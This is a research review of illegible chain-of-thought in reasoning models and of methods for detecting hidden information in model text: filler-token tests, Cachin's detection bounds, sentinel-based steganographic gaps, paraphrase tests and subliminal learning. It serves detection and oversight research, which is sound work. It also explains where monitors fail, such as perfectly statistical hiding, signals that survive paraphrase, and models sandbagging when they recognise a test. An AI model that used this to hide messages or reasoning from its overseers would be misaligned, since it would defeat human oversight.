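*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined 14 reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a chain of thought before they answer. Three models, DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ, often mixed random words, nonsensical phrases and foreign characters into their reasoning, but wrote their final answers in fluent prose. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Reasoning tended to be less legible on harder questions, and larger models tended to write less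 legibly than smaller ones trained in the same way.

Another language model, GPT-4o, scored how hard the reasoning was to read, with higher scores for harder text. R1 averaged 4.30 across three attempts at each of 100 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond test, with the multiple-choice options removed to make the questions harder.

To test whether models used the illegible text, Jose then cut off their reasoning at a legibility threshold and had them answer from what came before. Accuracy fell by 53%, which Jose took as a sign that the illegible text had helped the models answer correctly.

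However, cutting off a chain of thought removes more than the unreadable text. The model also lost any readable reasoning that followed, any statement of the answer, and the computation it would have done while writing. To interpret the 53% figure, we would need to know how much accuracy falls when we cut off a fully readable chain of thought at the same point.

### The rerun with another host

R1 is an open model, so many companies host copies of it. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist suspected that a badly configured copy had produced the garbled R1 text, which included the phrase "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one". In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with the same settings but with Novita as the host instead of Targon.

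With Novita, the average illegibility score was 2.30 instead of 4.30, and no example scored above 5. The paper reported that 29.4% of examples scored above 7, but nostalgebraist recalculated this from Jose's published data and found that only 20.3% scored 7 or above. Both figures are far higher than the zero found with Novita.

| Result | Targon (original) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Illegibility score of 7 or above | 20.3% | 0% |
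| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Jose recalled that the hosts with readable R1 text served a compressed copy of the model, but as far as nostalgebraist could tell, Targon and Novita used the same 8-bit compression. The accuracy figures are better evidence about which copy was faulty, because damage to a model should make its answers worse. The 4-point gap in correct answers could be chance, but the 11.5-point gap in incorrect answers is harder to explain by chance.

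The difference was larger on the questions where Targon's reasoning was least legible. On questions where its three attempts averaged 7 or above for illegibility, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. This probably exaggerates the gap, because picking the questions where Targon's text was worst also tends to pick attempts that went badly by chance. Running Targon a second time on those questions would have shown how large the exaggeration was.

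Jose found the rerun convincing and accepted that bad server setups had contaminated the R1 results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose also said the right approach would have been to test the model's abilities on several hosts instead of relying on the hosts' labels.

But Jose questioned whether the rerun was strong evidence that illegible text is useless. Such text could help a model reach the right answer and still be worse than the readable reasoning it might have written instead. Nostalgebraist agreed, and said they had claimed only that R1 did better with readable reasoning. They suspected that the illegible text was also no better than stopping the reasoning early, but had not tested this.

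Jose compared readable and unreadable reasoning by collecting 100 responses to each of 100 questions, and found little overall correlation between legibility and correctness. On many individual questions, the more legible responses were correct either more or less often than the others, but with 100 questions, chance alone would produce some of these differences. Jose still thought that parts of the paper showed models making some use of illegible text, and that the QwQ results probably depended less on the host, though without much confidence.

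### Length as an alternative explanation

The summary of *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models. It also warns about relying on language models to grade legibility, because different graders gave inconsistent scores and some may have marked text down for containing Chinese that made sense in context.

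In a different test on QwQ, the same researcher gave the model a complete chain of thought rather than a shortened one, generated several answers from it, and compared their accuracy with QwQ's usual accuracy on that question. Less legible chains led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after the researcher controlled for length. The apparent benefit of illegible text may therefore have come from longer reasoning.

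### Private notation or by-product

Even if the R1 examples came from a faulty server, other models may write strange text for other reasons. The main example is o3, an OpenAI model that produced phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In the LessWrong discussion *The unintelligibility is ours*, one contributor argued that o3's wording drifted because nothing in its training encouraged it to write like a person. The contributor rejected the explanation that o3 wrote this way because it was more efficient than English, since an efficient notation wouldn't need to repeat a word. Training that rewards correct final answers can also reinforce useless habits that happen to appear in successful attempts.

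Another contributor compared models' reasoning before safety training to the contributor's own illegible notes, which suggests that text can be useful to its writer even if nobody else can follow it. Some who hold this view concede that the endless repetition is useless but think the rest of the strange text helps the model somewhat.

Skeptics reply that newer models outperform o3 without writing so strangely. Their opponents suspect that developers trained those models, deliberately or by accident, to write readable English. The newer models are good evidence that a model doesn't need strange wording to perform well, but they don't show whether o3 made use of its strange wording. Someone with access to o3's full reasoning could find out by replacing the strange passages and measuring the effect.

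### Filler tokens

A model can benefit from text with no content. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small language models to say whether any three strings in a list of short digit strings added up to zero in every column, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three strings qualify because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits.

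With 12 strings in the list, models that answered immediately were right 66% of the time, which was close to the rate from guessing. Models that first wrote a row of dots were right 100% of the time.

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute if it answers immediately. Each dot gives it another set of internal vectors. One dot can hold the sum of one pair of strings, and a later layer can look for a third string that brings the total to zero. To check whether the dots' vectors held useful results, the researchers froze a trained model except for its last attention layer, then retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose as they allowed more dots, reaching 98% with 60% of the original number.

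The dots looked the same whether the answer was true or false, and their number depended only on the length of the list, so the visible text had no mutual information with the answer. An investigator who deleted the dots and saw accuracy drop would have been wrong to conclude that they were a code.

The models did not easily learn to use the dots. Those that Pfau and colleagues trained only on rows of dots did no better than models that answered immediately. Models succeeded when their training also included written solutions whose steps could all be done at the same time, but not when each step depended on earlier ones. Earlier tests on the commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had found no benefit from filler.

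Newer models can benefit without this special training. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) had models count from 1 to 100 before answering arithmetic questions. Many leading models improved, and Gemini 3 and Claude Opus gained the most. GPT-5.5 rose from 98.5% to 100% on four-digit multiplication, while GLM-5 showed no significant gain.

*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found similar effects in open models. On questions that required recalling two numbers and adding them, counting raised Kimi's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6%, and 50 dots raised DeepSeek's from 21.1% to 24.1%. The filler helped only when it came after the question. A language model processes text from left to right, so it cannot use filler to work on a question that comes later.

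### Replacing the unreadable spans

The following test separates the effect of a passage's content from the effect of its length. It requires access to the full chain of thought and a model that can continue from edited reasoning. Some commercial services show only a summary of the reasoning or don't allow edits to it.

1. Check the model on a second host, to rule out a serving fault.
2. Choose questions that the model usually gets right with its reasoning and wrong without it.
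3. Mark the unreadable spans without looking at whether each answer was correct.
4. Make several versions of each chain of thought, changing only the marked spans. Except when deleting a span, keep the number of tokens the same.
5. Run the model many times from the end of the last changed span in each version, and record how often it answers correctly.
6. Average the results for each question before comparing versions.

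Suppose two models produce these results.

| Version of the span | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 70% |
| Deleted | 50% | 50% |
| Dots of the same length | 69% | 51% |
| Unreadable text of the same length from another question | 68% | 45% |

Deleting the reasoning lowers both models' accuracy by 20 points. For Model A, almost any text of the same length works as well as the original, so the benefit probably came from extra computation. For Model B, neither dots nor unrelated text works as well as the original, which is good evidence that the content helped.

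The model should do better with its original reasoning than with unrelated text, with filler, or with the reasoning deleted. Unrelated text isn't a sufficient comparison because text from another question can mislead a model, as the wrong caches did in tests of vector channels. Filler can also disrupt the model, so more than one kind is worth trying.

Paraphrasing is less useful for text that nobody can read, because a drop in accuracy may only mean that the paraphraser lost the meaning. The investigator can instead test whether readable reasoning would have worked better by generating many new continuations from just before the unreadable span and comparing the accuracy of the readable and unreadable ones. The continuations compared should match in length. They should also come from the same question, since hard questions may produce both wrong answers and unreadable text.

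The investigator should also decide whether the model may keep reasoning after the changed span. A model that keeps reasoning can redo the missing work, which makes the original span look less useful than it was. Requiring an immediate answer prevents this, but also removes any readable reasoning that came after the span. Comparing both versions shows how much the model can recover.

#### Scores based on the model's own probabilities

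When an investigator can see the probabilities that a model gives to possible answers, fewer runs are necessary. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, take the probability p of the model's answer after its original reasoning and the probability q of the same answer after a change. Their score is

(log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

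The score is zero if the change makes no difference and approaches 1 as q approaches zero. It is called Necessity when the change removes the reasoning, and Substantivity when the change replaces the reasoning with the same number of tokens of reasoning from an unrelated task. A third score, Paraphrasability, reverses the sign, so a negative value means rewording made the answer less likely.

High Necessity with Substantivity near zero suggests that the model benefits from writing text but not from the text's content. If both are high, the content probably matters. To test the scores, the researchers trained some models to reason in a fixed code, some to write irrelevant reasoning before correct answers, and some to justify answers they already had. They report that the scores identified and distinguished these models.

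A fall in probability from 99% to 90% gives a score of 0.83, while a larger fall from 50% to 25% gives only 0.33, so the investigator should report the probabilities as well. The scores also track the model's original answer, even if it was wrong, so they measure whether the reasoning influenced the answer. The investigator still has to compare accuracy to find out whether the reasoning helped.

#### Where the answer is written

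A model can also seem to benefit from reasoning when it is only copying the answer stated there. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, inserted errors into the last third of worked solutions to school math problems and gave the solutions to a small model. Its accuracy fell by 76 percentage points. After Garcia removed the line stating the final answer, the same kind of errors lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so the model had mostly been copying that answer.

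Garcia also gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer. Models with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) almost never answered correctly. A 14-billion-parameter model followed the wrong answer 30% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter model did so about 1% of the time.

This matters for unreadable text because a garbled passage can end with a clear answer, as one of R1's did with a boxed "2". An investigator should remove stated answers from every version before testing the rest of the passage. Garcia also recommends measuring accuracy with the question alone and testing changes at every position in the reasoning, not just at the end.

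### Models trained on scrambled reasoning

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on computer-generated math problems, altering the reasoning that accompanied each problem. In some versions they shuffled the tokens in the opening sentences into a single unreadable block. In others they replaced the reasoning with reasoning from a different problem or removed it. The models learned to write the kind of text they were trained on before answering.

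| Reasoning used in training | Accuracy on problems of up to 15 steps | Accuracy on 15-step problems |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 98.8% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% |
| All sentences shuffled | 66.6% | 4.8% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% |

The models that wrote reasoning for the wrong problem got 82% of answers right, while models that wrote no reasoning got 88%, so the irrelevant text didn't help.

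On 15-step problems, models trained with 30% of sentences shuffled scored 75%, compared with 25% for models that wrote no reasoning. A partly unreadable chain of thought can therefore be very useful, but the benefit may have come entirely from the 70% of sentences that remained intact. To test the shuffled block itself, we would need to replace it with filler and leave the other sentences alone. When the researchers shuffled everything, the models did worse than those that wrote no reasoning.

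### Scores for legibility and coverage

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) introduced two scores that require only the question, the reasoning and the answer. Legibility measures whether a person can follow the text. Coverage measures whether the text contains all the steps a person would need to reach the same answer. A language model grades each from 0 to 4.

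Legibility and coverage scores can differ greatly. A complete solution in German to a question in English gets 0 for legibility but 4 for coverage, because its translation would contain every step. A row of dots gets 0 for coverage. But if nobody can decode a text, a grader cannot know whether it contains the necessary steps, so a low coverage score is not evidence that the text lacks content.

The researchers checked the grader by deliberately damaging good reasoning. Encoding the reasoning or rewriting it in an invented language lowered the legibility score, and removing important steps lowered coverage. They then graded five models on difficult questions, counting only correct answers. The table shows the average scores as percentages of the maximum.

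| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

R1's score supports the view that its reasoning is normally readable, but the score excluded incorrect answers, which could have hidden some illegible text. In Jose's original data, 42 of the 60 least legible R1 responses led to incorrect answers, so the same exclusion would have removed most of them. An investigator looking for unreadable reasoning should score correct and incorrect answers separately.

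Legible reasoning isn't always sound either. On the hardest problems that Puduppully and colleagues tested, 31.6% of correct answers from the model trained on correct reasoning came with invalid reasoning. In about half of these invalid chains, a reader could have found an error only by comparing the chain with the problem. Readable text can also hide a message, and detecting one requires different tests.

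### Whether a weaker model can use the reasoning

Another way to measure legibility is to see whether other models can use the text. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) had two small models finish problems from the beginnings of chains of thought written by 12 stronger models. Their main score, first-order transfer utility, is the small models' average accuracy across beginnings of different lengths. If a small model were right 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time after each successive quarter of the reasoning, the score would be 50%.

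Part of this score comes from problems that the small models could have solved alone. The researchers compared the stronger models only on problems that all of them had solved, so differences in the score still reflect differences in their reasoning.

GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models but ranked tenth on transfer utility. Kimi K2 ranked first and DeepSeek-R1 third. Longer reasoning tended to transfer better, but the rankings stayed fairly similar after the researchers controlled for length, with a correlation of 0.73. They also checked whether the small models were simply finding the answer in the text, and found that the point at which the answer first appeared was only weakly related to the score.

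Transfer utility helped predict whether a small model could detect errors in the reasoning. The researchers inserted errors into solutions to competition math problems and measured the share of the small model's warnings that were correct. That share had a correlation of 0.90 with transfer utility, or 0.84 after controlling for length. On graduate-level science questions, the correlation fell from 0.77 to −0.09 after controlling for length, probably because the small model didn't know enough science to check the facts.

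To adapt this method to an unreadable passage, an investigator can give one group of readers the passage and another group a passage of the same length written for a different question. If the first group solves more problems, the passage contains information that those readers can use. If it doesn't, the readers may just be too weak, so the test is worth repeating with a fresh copy of the model that wrote the passage.

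## Testing readable text for hidden information

An investigator who suspects a hidden message in an agent's fluent English can compare the text with normal writing or compare what different readers learn from it. Comparing texts requires only the text and a sample of normal writing. Comparing readers also requires access to the receiver, but it can work even when the text looks completely normal.

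### A choice between two hypotheses

Steganalysis treats detection as a choice between two explanations: either the text is normal, or it contains a hidden message. A detector can raise a false alarm about normal text or miss a hidden message. In *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, Cachin (2000) worked out how well any detector can do. The answer depends on the relative entropy between the two kinds of text:

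D = Σ p(t) log₂ [p(t) / q(t)]

Here p(t) is the probability of text t in normal writing, q(t) is its probability when there is a hidden message, and the sum runs over all possible texts. D is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge.

Suppose an agent opens 50% of its normal messages with a greeting, but 56% of its messages with hidden content, and the two kinds of message are otherwise alike. D is then 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.56) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.44), or about 0.01 bits per message.

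Cachin proved that a detector with no false alarms must miss at least a fraction 2^(−D) of the texts that contain hidden messages, where D is the relative entropy in bits between ordinary texts and texts with hidden messages. Relative entropies add up over independent messages, so the minimum for n messages is 2^(−nD). The table shows this minimum for D = 0.01 bits per message.

| Messages examined together | Total D (bits) | Minimum share missed |
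|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 93.3% |
| 100 | 1 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.1% |

A detector may do much worse than this minimum. In the greeting example, any pattern of greetings could also occur in normal text, so a detector that can catch hidden information will also raise some false alarms. If it flags every set of ten messages with at least eight greetings, it wrongly flags 5.5% of normal sets and still misses 89% of sets with hidden information. If it flags every set of 1,000 messages with at least 527 greetings, it wrongly flags about 5% and misses fewer than 2%.

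Cachin also showed that processing a text cannot increase the relative entropy. A more powerful AI model therefore cannot exceed the limit by reading the same text, although more text or information from outside the text can help. Hiding can in principle be statistically perfect, meaning that the relative entropy is zero and no detector that examines only the text can do better than guessing.

### Why real detectors do worse

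Cachin's limit applies even to a detector that knows the exact probability of every text under both explanations. Real investigators have to estimate these probabilities from samples because nobody has an exact model of normal English. *Detection of Hiding in the Least Significant Bit* (Dabeer et al., 2004) makes a similar point about images. If the best possible test is wrong 30% of the time in an idealized setting, practical detectors cannot be expected to do better.

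The calculation for many messages also assumes that they are independent and that the sender hides something in all of them or none. Messages in a conversation often repeat earlier ones, so 1,000 of them may provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent ones. If only one message in a hundred had hidden content, the agent would use greetings in 50.06% of its messages overall, and the relative entropy would be about 10,000 times smaller.

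The result depends heavily on the reference sample of normal text, because a detector flags any difference from that sample, whatever the cause. If the sample consists of news articles, the detector may flag almost anything an agent writes. If it consists of the same agent's text from a month earlier, a new task or a software update could trigger a false alarm. If the sample itself contains hidden messages, the detector will learn to treat them as normal.

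The reference text should come from the same model version, given the same instructions and similar tasks. Cachin's model accounts for outside events, such as news or weather, by comparing texts written under the same conditions, and an investigator with a good log can do the same. The investigator should also set aside some normal text to measure the false alarm rate, which must be very low if hidden messages are rare.

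There may be no trustworthy reference sample of a model's private reasoning. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out that to collect one, an investigator would already need to know which reasoning contains no hidden content. Normal reasoning also differs between models, so a sample from one may not suit another. Asking a language model whether the text looks suspicious doesn't solve the problem, because text with hidden content can look ordinary, and odd wording, like o3's, can be a harmless result of training.

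### Usable information

Mutual information measures what an ideal reader could learn from a message, but real readers have limited knowledge and computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an opponent's encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the opponent's plans even though someone without the key cannot learn the plans from them.

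Usable information measures what a particular set of readers, V, can extract from a message M about a state S:

I_V(M→S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|M)

A reader's score is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct state after seeing the message, averaged over many cases. H_V(S|M) is the lowest score that any reader in V can achieve, and H_V(S) is the lowest score without the message. If V includes every possible reader, usable information equals mutual information.

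Suppose a coded message identifies one of four equally likely gates, two in the north and two in the south. The message has 2 bits of mutual information with the gate. A reader with the codebook can use both bits, and a reader who knows only which codes refer to northern gates can use 1 bit. Someone who knows nothing about the code can use none.

Processing can increase usable information but not mutual information. For example, translating the message would make both bits usable by anyone who understands the translation. The classifier test described earlier measures usable information for a single classifier.

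### Comparing readers who can and cannot decode the text

In February 2026, Anwar and colleagues proposed detecting hidden content by measuring how useful it is. If a text hides something, a reader who can decode it should benefit more than an equally capable reader who cannot, whom they call a sentinel. The investigator gives both readers a task with known answers and measures how well each does with and without the text.

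I_rec = receiver's best score with the text − its best score without it

I_sen = sentinel's best score with the text − its best score without it

steganographic gap = I_rec − I_sen

normalized gap = 1 − I_sen / I_rec

Suppose the text raises the receiver's accuracy from 40% to 90% and the sentinel's from 40% to 50%. The gains are 50 and 10 percentage points, so the gap is 40 points. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalized gap of 0.8, which means the sentinel's gain is a fifth of the receiver's. The normalized gap is unreliable if the text barely helps the receiver, because the divisor is then close to zero.

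#### The experiments

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on text in which they had created hidden content. They first gave the receiver readable reasoning and the sentinel a version with some words scrambled. The normalized gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words scrambled to 1 with every word scrambled. This confirms that the measure tracks a difference between readers, but the researchers had created that difference themselves.

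In a more realistic test, they trained versions of a model to keep track of coin flips while writing out their reasoning. One version used ordinary words, while the others used two or four private codewords for heads and tails.

| Receiver | Sentinel | Receiver's gain (points) | Normalized gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four codewords | Ordinary words | 52 | 0.92 |
| Four codewords | Two codewords | 52 | 0.29 |
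| Four codewords | Four codewords | 52 | About 0 |
| Two codewords | Ordinary words | 50 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary words | Ordinary words | 35 | 0.01 |

The sentinel faced two unfamiliar codewords in both the pair with a gap of 0.29 and the pair with a gap of 0.70. An investigator therefore has to measure how much a sentinel understands, because counting unfamiliar words would not predict it. Sentinels given more time to reason worked out the codewords more often, and the gap shrank.

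The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher and tested whether other models could recover a secret from it. The gap grew as training examples increased from 2,000 to 6,000, and it was smaller for sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on the newer GPT-5. The researchers suggest that models from the same family may share tendencies that help them decode one another's text, though stricter safeguards in GPT-5 could also explain the difference.

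#### How the gap depends on the question

The gap measures only information that helps with the chosen task. In one experiment, the researchers scrambled words but left numbers readable. The gap was near zero when the readers had to solve the problem, because the numbers were enough, but large when they had to say whether the reasoning mentioned being tested. An investigator who used only the first task would have missed that hidden information.

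The measure also excludes information that any capable reader can extract. The researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications without naming the applicant's nationality. The loan decisions in the data depended on nationality, and the model learned to reflect this in the tone of its summaries. Both the receiver and the sentinel then predicted the decisions with about 88% accuracy, although the applicants' finances alone allowed only about 70%.

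The gap was not positive, because the sentinel could use the tone as well as the receiver could. But a person might read such a summary without noticing that its tone revealed the decision, so an investigator should report the sentinel's own gain as well as the gap.

#### What the investigator needs

The test requires a text that both readers can see, a safe setting for observing their decisions, and a task where any hidden content would affect their scores. It will miss a message that the receiver acts on only weeks later.

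It also requires a receiver that can use the hidden content and does so during the test. For private reasoning, the receiver is usually the model that wrote the text. If the agents belong to different companies, the investigator may have no access to the intended receiver. Even with access, the investigator may not get the receiver's best performance, because a poorly chosen prompt can hide its ability and a model that recognizes the test might deliberately do badly.

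The sentinel has to be about as capable as the receiver. A weaker sentinel may gain less from the text than the receiver does because it cannot follow the argument, and that gap would look like hidden content. If the gap persists with several capable sentinels, weakness is a less likely explanation. The gap still would not show that the sender meant to hide anything, because models can share knowledge that an outsider lacks.

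### Comparing text before and after paraphrasing

A paraphrase should preserve the visible meaning of a text but may destroy a message hidden in the text's exact wording. To test for such a message, an investigator can replay the receiver's decisions, as described earlier, with a paraphrase in place of the original.

Anwar and colleagues describe a related test that Anthropic has used to look for codes in its models' reasoning. The models may have learned such codes during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful answers.

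1. Collect reasoning that led the model to correct answers.
2. Have another model paraphrase it.
3. Train one copy of the model from before reinforcement learning on the original reasoning, and another copy on the paraphrases.
4. Compare the two copies on new problems.

If the copy trained on the originals does better, the exact wording may have carried useful information. But the paraphraser may instead have removed ordinary reasoning steps or made the text harder to learn from. If both copies do equally well, hidden content may have survived the paraphrasing, or both copies may have failed to learn to use it.

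Anwar and colleagues tested the paraphrasing step with loan summaries that carried known hidden signals. Two signals were in the formatting, two in the choice of words or grammar, and two in what the summaries claimed. A trained reader used the signals to predict whether each application was labeled accepted or rejected in the data. With the original summaries, it was right every time, while a reader relying on the finances alone was right about 70% of the time. The table shows the trained reader's accuracy after a light paraphrase, which kept much of the original wording, and after a heavy one meant to disrupt every kind of signal.

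| Location of the signal | Original | Light paraphrase | Heavy paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting, first signal | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Formatting, second signal | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Wording, first signal | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Wording, second signal | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Meaning, first signal | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Meaning, second signal | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The signals carried by the meaning survived because a good paraphrase preserves meaning. The heavy paraphrase disrupted the other four signals but also damaged the visible content. A language model compared samples of the summaries with their paraphrases and judged that the light paraphrase preserved the content in 97% of cases and the heavy one in 84%. One paraphrase changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of the same amount.

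A sentinel can help separate these effects. Suppose paraphrasing lowers the receiver's accuracy from 90% to 65% and the sentinel's from 70% to 68%. Damage to the visible content probably explains only about 2 points of the receiver's 25-point drop. The investigator should also paraphrase similar text known to contain no hidden message, to see how much the receiver's accuracy normally falls.

In the loan experiment, the receiver beat the sentinel by 27 to 52 points on the original summaries, so comparing the two readers detected all six signals. But the researchers had planted the signals and trained the receiver to use them, and an investigator often has no such reader. One of the largest gaps was also misleading, since the sentinel scored 48% partly because the summaries' style was unfamiliar. When it rewrote them in its own style before deciding, its score rose to 65%.

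### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through text that appears unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they told one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then trained a second model, the student, on what remained. The student became more likely to name the owl as its favorite animal.

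Inspecting the numbers revealed no sign of the preference. The preference passed to students that had the same starting weights (the model's internal values before training) as the teacher, but generally not to others. The numbers therefore depended on the teacher's state and influenced the student, but there was no evidence that the teacher was trying to communicate.

A hidden signal may convey a topic rather than the teacher's attitude toward it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained some student models on numbers from teachers told to love cats and others on numbers from teachers told to hate them. Before training, the model named a cat in 8% of its answers about animals it loved. The figure rose to 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 39% for students of cat-hating ones. An investigator who tested only the cat-loving teacher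 could have wrongly concluded that the numbers conveyed a liking for cats.

#### Why the starting model matters

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the effect to a single shift in the model's internal vectors. Telling a teacher model to love an animal moves its vectors in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student model trained to reproduce those numbers learns a similar shift, which also changes its answers about animals.

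The link between the shift and the numbers is specific to each model. When the researchers applied a trait's vector to the model it came from, that model generally became better at predicting the numbers its biased version had written. But when they applied the OLMo model's vectors to OLMo, it became worse at predicting numbers from biased versions of another model, Qwen. Different models represent the same concepts in different ways, so the clues in one model's numbers can be useless or misleading to another.

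Using a different starting model doesn't guarantee protection from a hidden signal. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) used one small model to select existing examples of preferred and rejected answers that agreed with a hidden instruction. Training on these examples also changed unrelated models, for instance by making them more inclined to flatter users.

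#### Information that a student fails to learn

Hu and colleagues also showed that training data can contain a trait even when no student acquires it. They searched for an instruction that would make the original model most likely to produce the data. In theory, given enough unfiltered output from an instructed model, no other instruction fits the data better than the one the model received.

Their method first finds a set of vectors that helps the model predict the data well when used in place of a written instruction. The same model then puts those vectors into words, and the method keeps the wording with which the model predicts the data best. On number sequences from Qwen teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, the method named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while a search in which GPT-5.4-mini proposed the instructions never did.

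The two searches also worked in different ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a different model. Six other methods that used Qwen's own internal calculations also failed in all 20 runs, and many of the instructions they found were gibberish. An investigator therefore needs both a suitable reader and a suitable way to extract the information.

When the researchers trained two Llama students in the usual way, the data barely changed them. The method that succeeded with Qwen still recovered traits from that data, and both students acquired traits after the researchers changed the training, for example by adding 16 arbitrary tokens to the students' instructions. The failure of the usual training was therefore not evidence that the data lacked the information.

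Other experiments confirm that the effect depends on training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights instead of a small add-on. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. One student named wolves 50.4% of the time with the same opening instructions as in training, but only 12.9% of the time when the instructions were blank. Before training, the rate was 8.9%. An investigator who changed the instructions before testing could have missed most of the effect.

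#### Testing for a subliminal signal

Given the sender's starting model and enough of its output, an investigator can test for such a signal by training new students.

1. Train several copies of the starting model on the suspect text.
2. Train the same number on similar text from a version of the sender without the suspected trait.
3. Keep the same opening instructions during training and testing, and try more than one training setting.
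4. Ask all the students the same questions and compare their answers.

Nief and colleagues found that results varied much more between separately generated datasets than between repeated training runs on the same data, so a test that trains many students on a single dataset is not enough.

This test works only if the investigator asks about the right trait. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a way to find an unknown trait. They had one teacher generate datasets for several tasks, then trained a separate copy of the starting model on each. A trait present in all the teacher's output should change every copy in a similar way, while task-specific skills should change the copies by differing amounts. The researchers therefore looked for the most consistent change and exaggerated it. When the trait was a preference for an animal,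 the exaggerated models began mentioning that animal in answers about other topics.

The search always returns some change, even if there is no trait, so the evidence has to come from how the exaggerated model behaves. With access to the trained students' weights, Amjith and colleagues could also identify nearly every student's trait from the weight changes alone, by finding which words those changes favored.

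Running the text through the right model and inspecting its internal vectors may not be enough to detect hidden information. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) studied teacher models that researchers had biased by altering their internal vectors. When the original model processed the teachers' data, the bias showed up in its gradients, which indicate how training on the data would change the weights, but not as a simple pattern in its vectors.

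### Choosing readers for the tests

Many of the tests in earlier sections can use a separate model to translate messages, continue another model's reasoning or judge whether text looks suspicious. Subliminal learning shows that such a reader can fail because its starting weights differ from the sender's, even if it is more capable than the sender. If a single outside model reads the text and finds nothing, the investigator can conclude only that this model could not extract any hidden information with the method used.

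The readers should therefore include a copy of the sender's starting model and a capable model from another family, each given the same task, examples and training. Comparing their results can suggest what kind of signal is present.

| Same starting model | Different model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gains from the text | Gains from the text | Many readers can use the information |
| Gains from the text | No gain | The signal may be specific to one model family, or the other reader may be too weak |
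| No gain | Gains from the text | The same-model reader may be too weak or have unsuitable instructions |
| No gain | No gain | Neither reader could use any information about the tested question |

Giving a reader the same information in plain language, as in the earlier tests of receivers, will show whether the reader is too weak for the task.

However, a copy of the same model can be a poor sentinel. If it decodes the hidden content as well as the receiver does, the steganographic gap will be close to zero. Investigators should report each reader's gain separately, because a large gain for both is evidence of hidden information that the gap alone would not show.

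## Telling coordination from coincidence

Two trading agents from different companies may sell the same stock in the same minute without ever having communicated, because anything that influences both of them can make them act alike. Before searching their messages for a hidden channel, an investigator needs to know how often the agents would act alike without any messages.

### Why agents agree without messages

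Copies of one model tend to make the same choices, including the same mistakes, when given the same input. Agents built on different models may have similar instructions, have read the same news, or pick whatever option seems most obvious. Two people who have to meet in Paris but can't call each other might both go to the Eiffel Tower, because each expects the other to think of it. Game theorists call such a choice a Schelling point.

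A shared default can produce a lot of agreement. If two agents independently pick the more obvious of two options 89% of the time, they both pick it in 79% of cases and both pick the other option in 1%. They therefore agree about 80% of the time without exchanging anything.

Suppose an investigator runs 500 pairs of copies with messages blocked, and 400 pairs (80%) agree. Another 500 pairs can exchange messages, and 410 of them (82%) agree. The overall rate is 81%, so the standard error, which measures how much the difference between the groups would typically vary by chance, is

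√(0.81 × 0.19 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.025

The observed difference of 0.02 is about 0.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 42% of the time. Without the blocked pairs for comparison, the investigator might have taken 82% agreement as strong evidence of communication.

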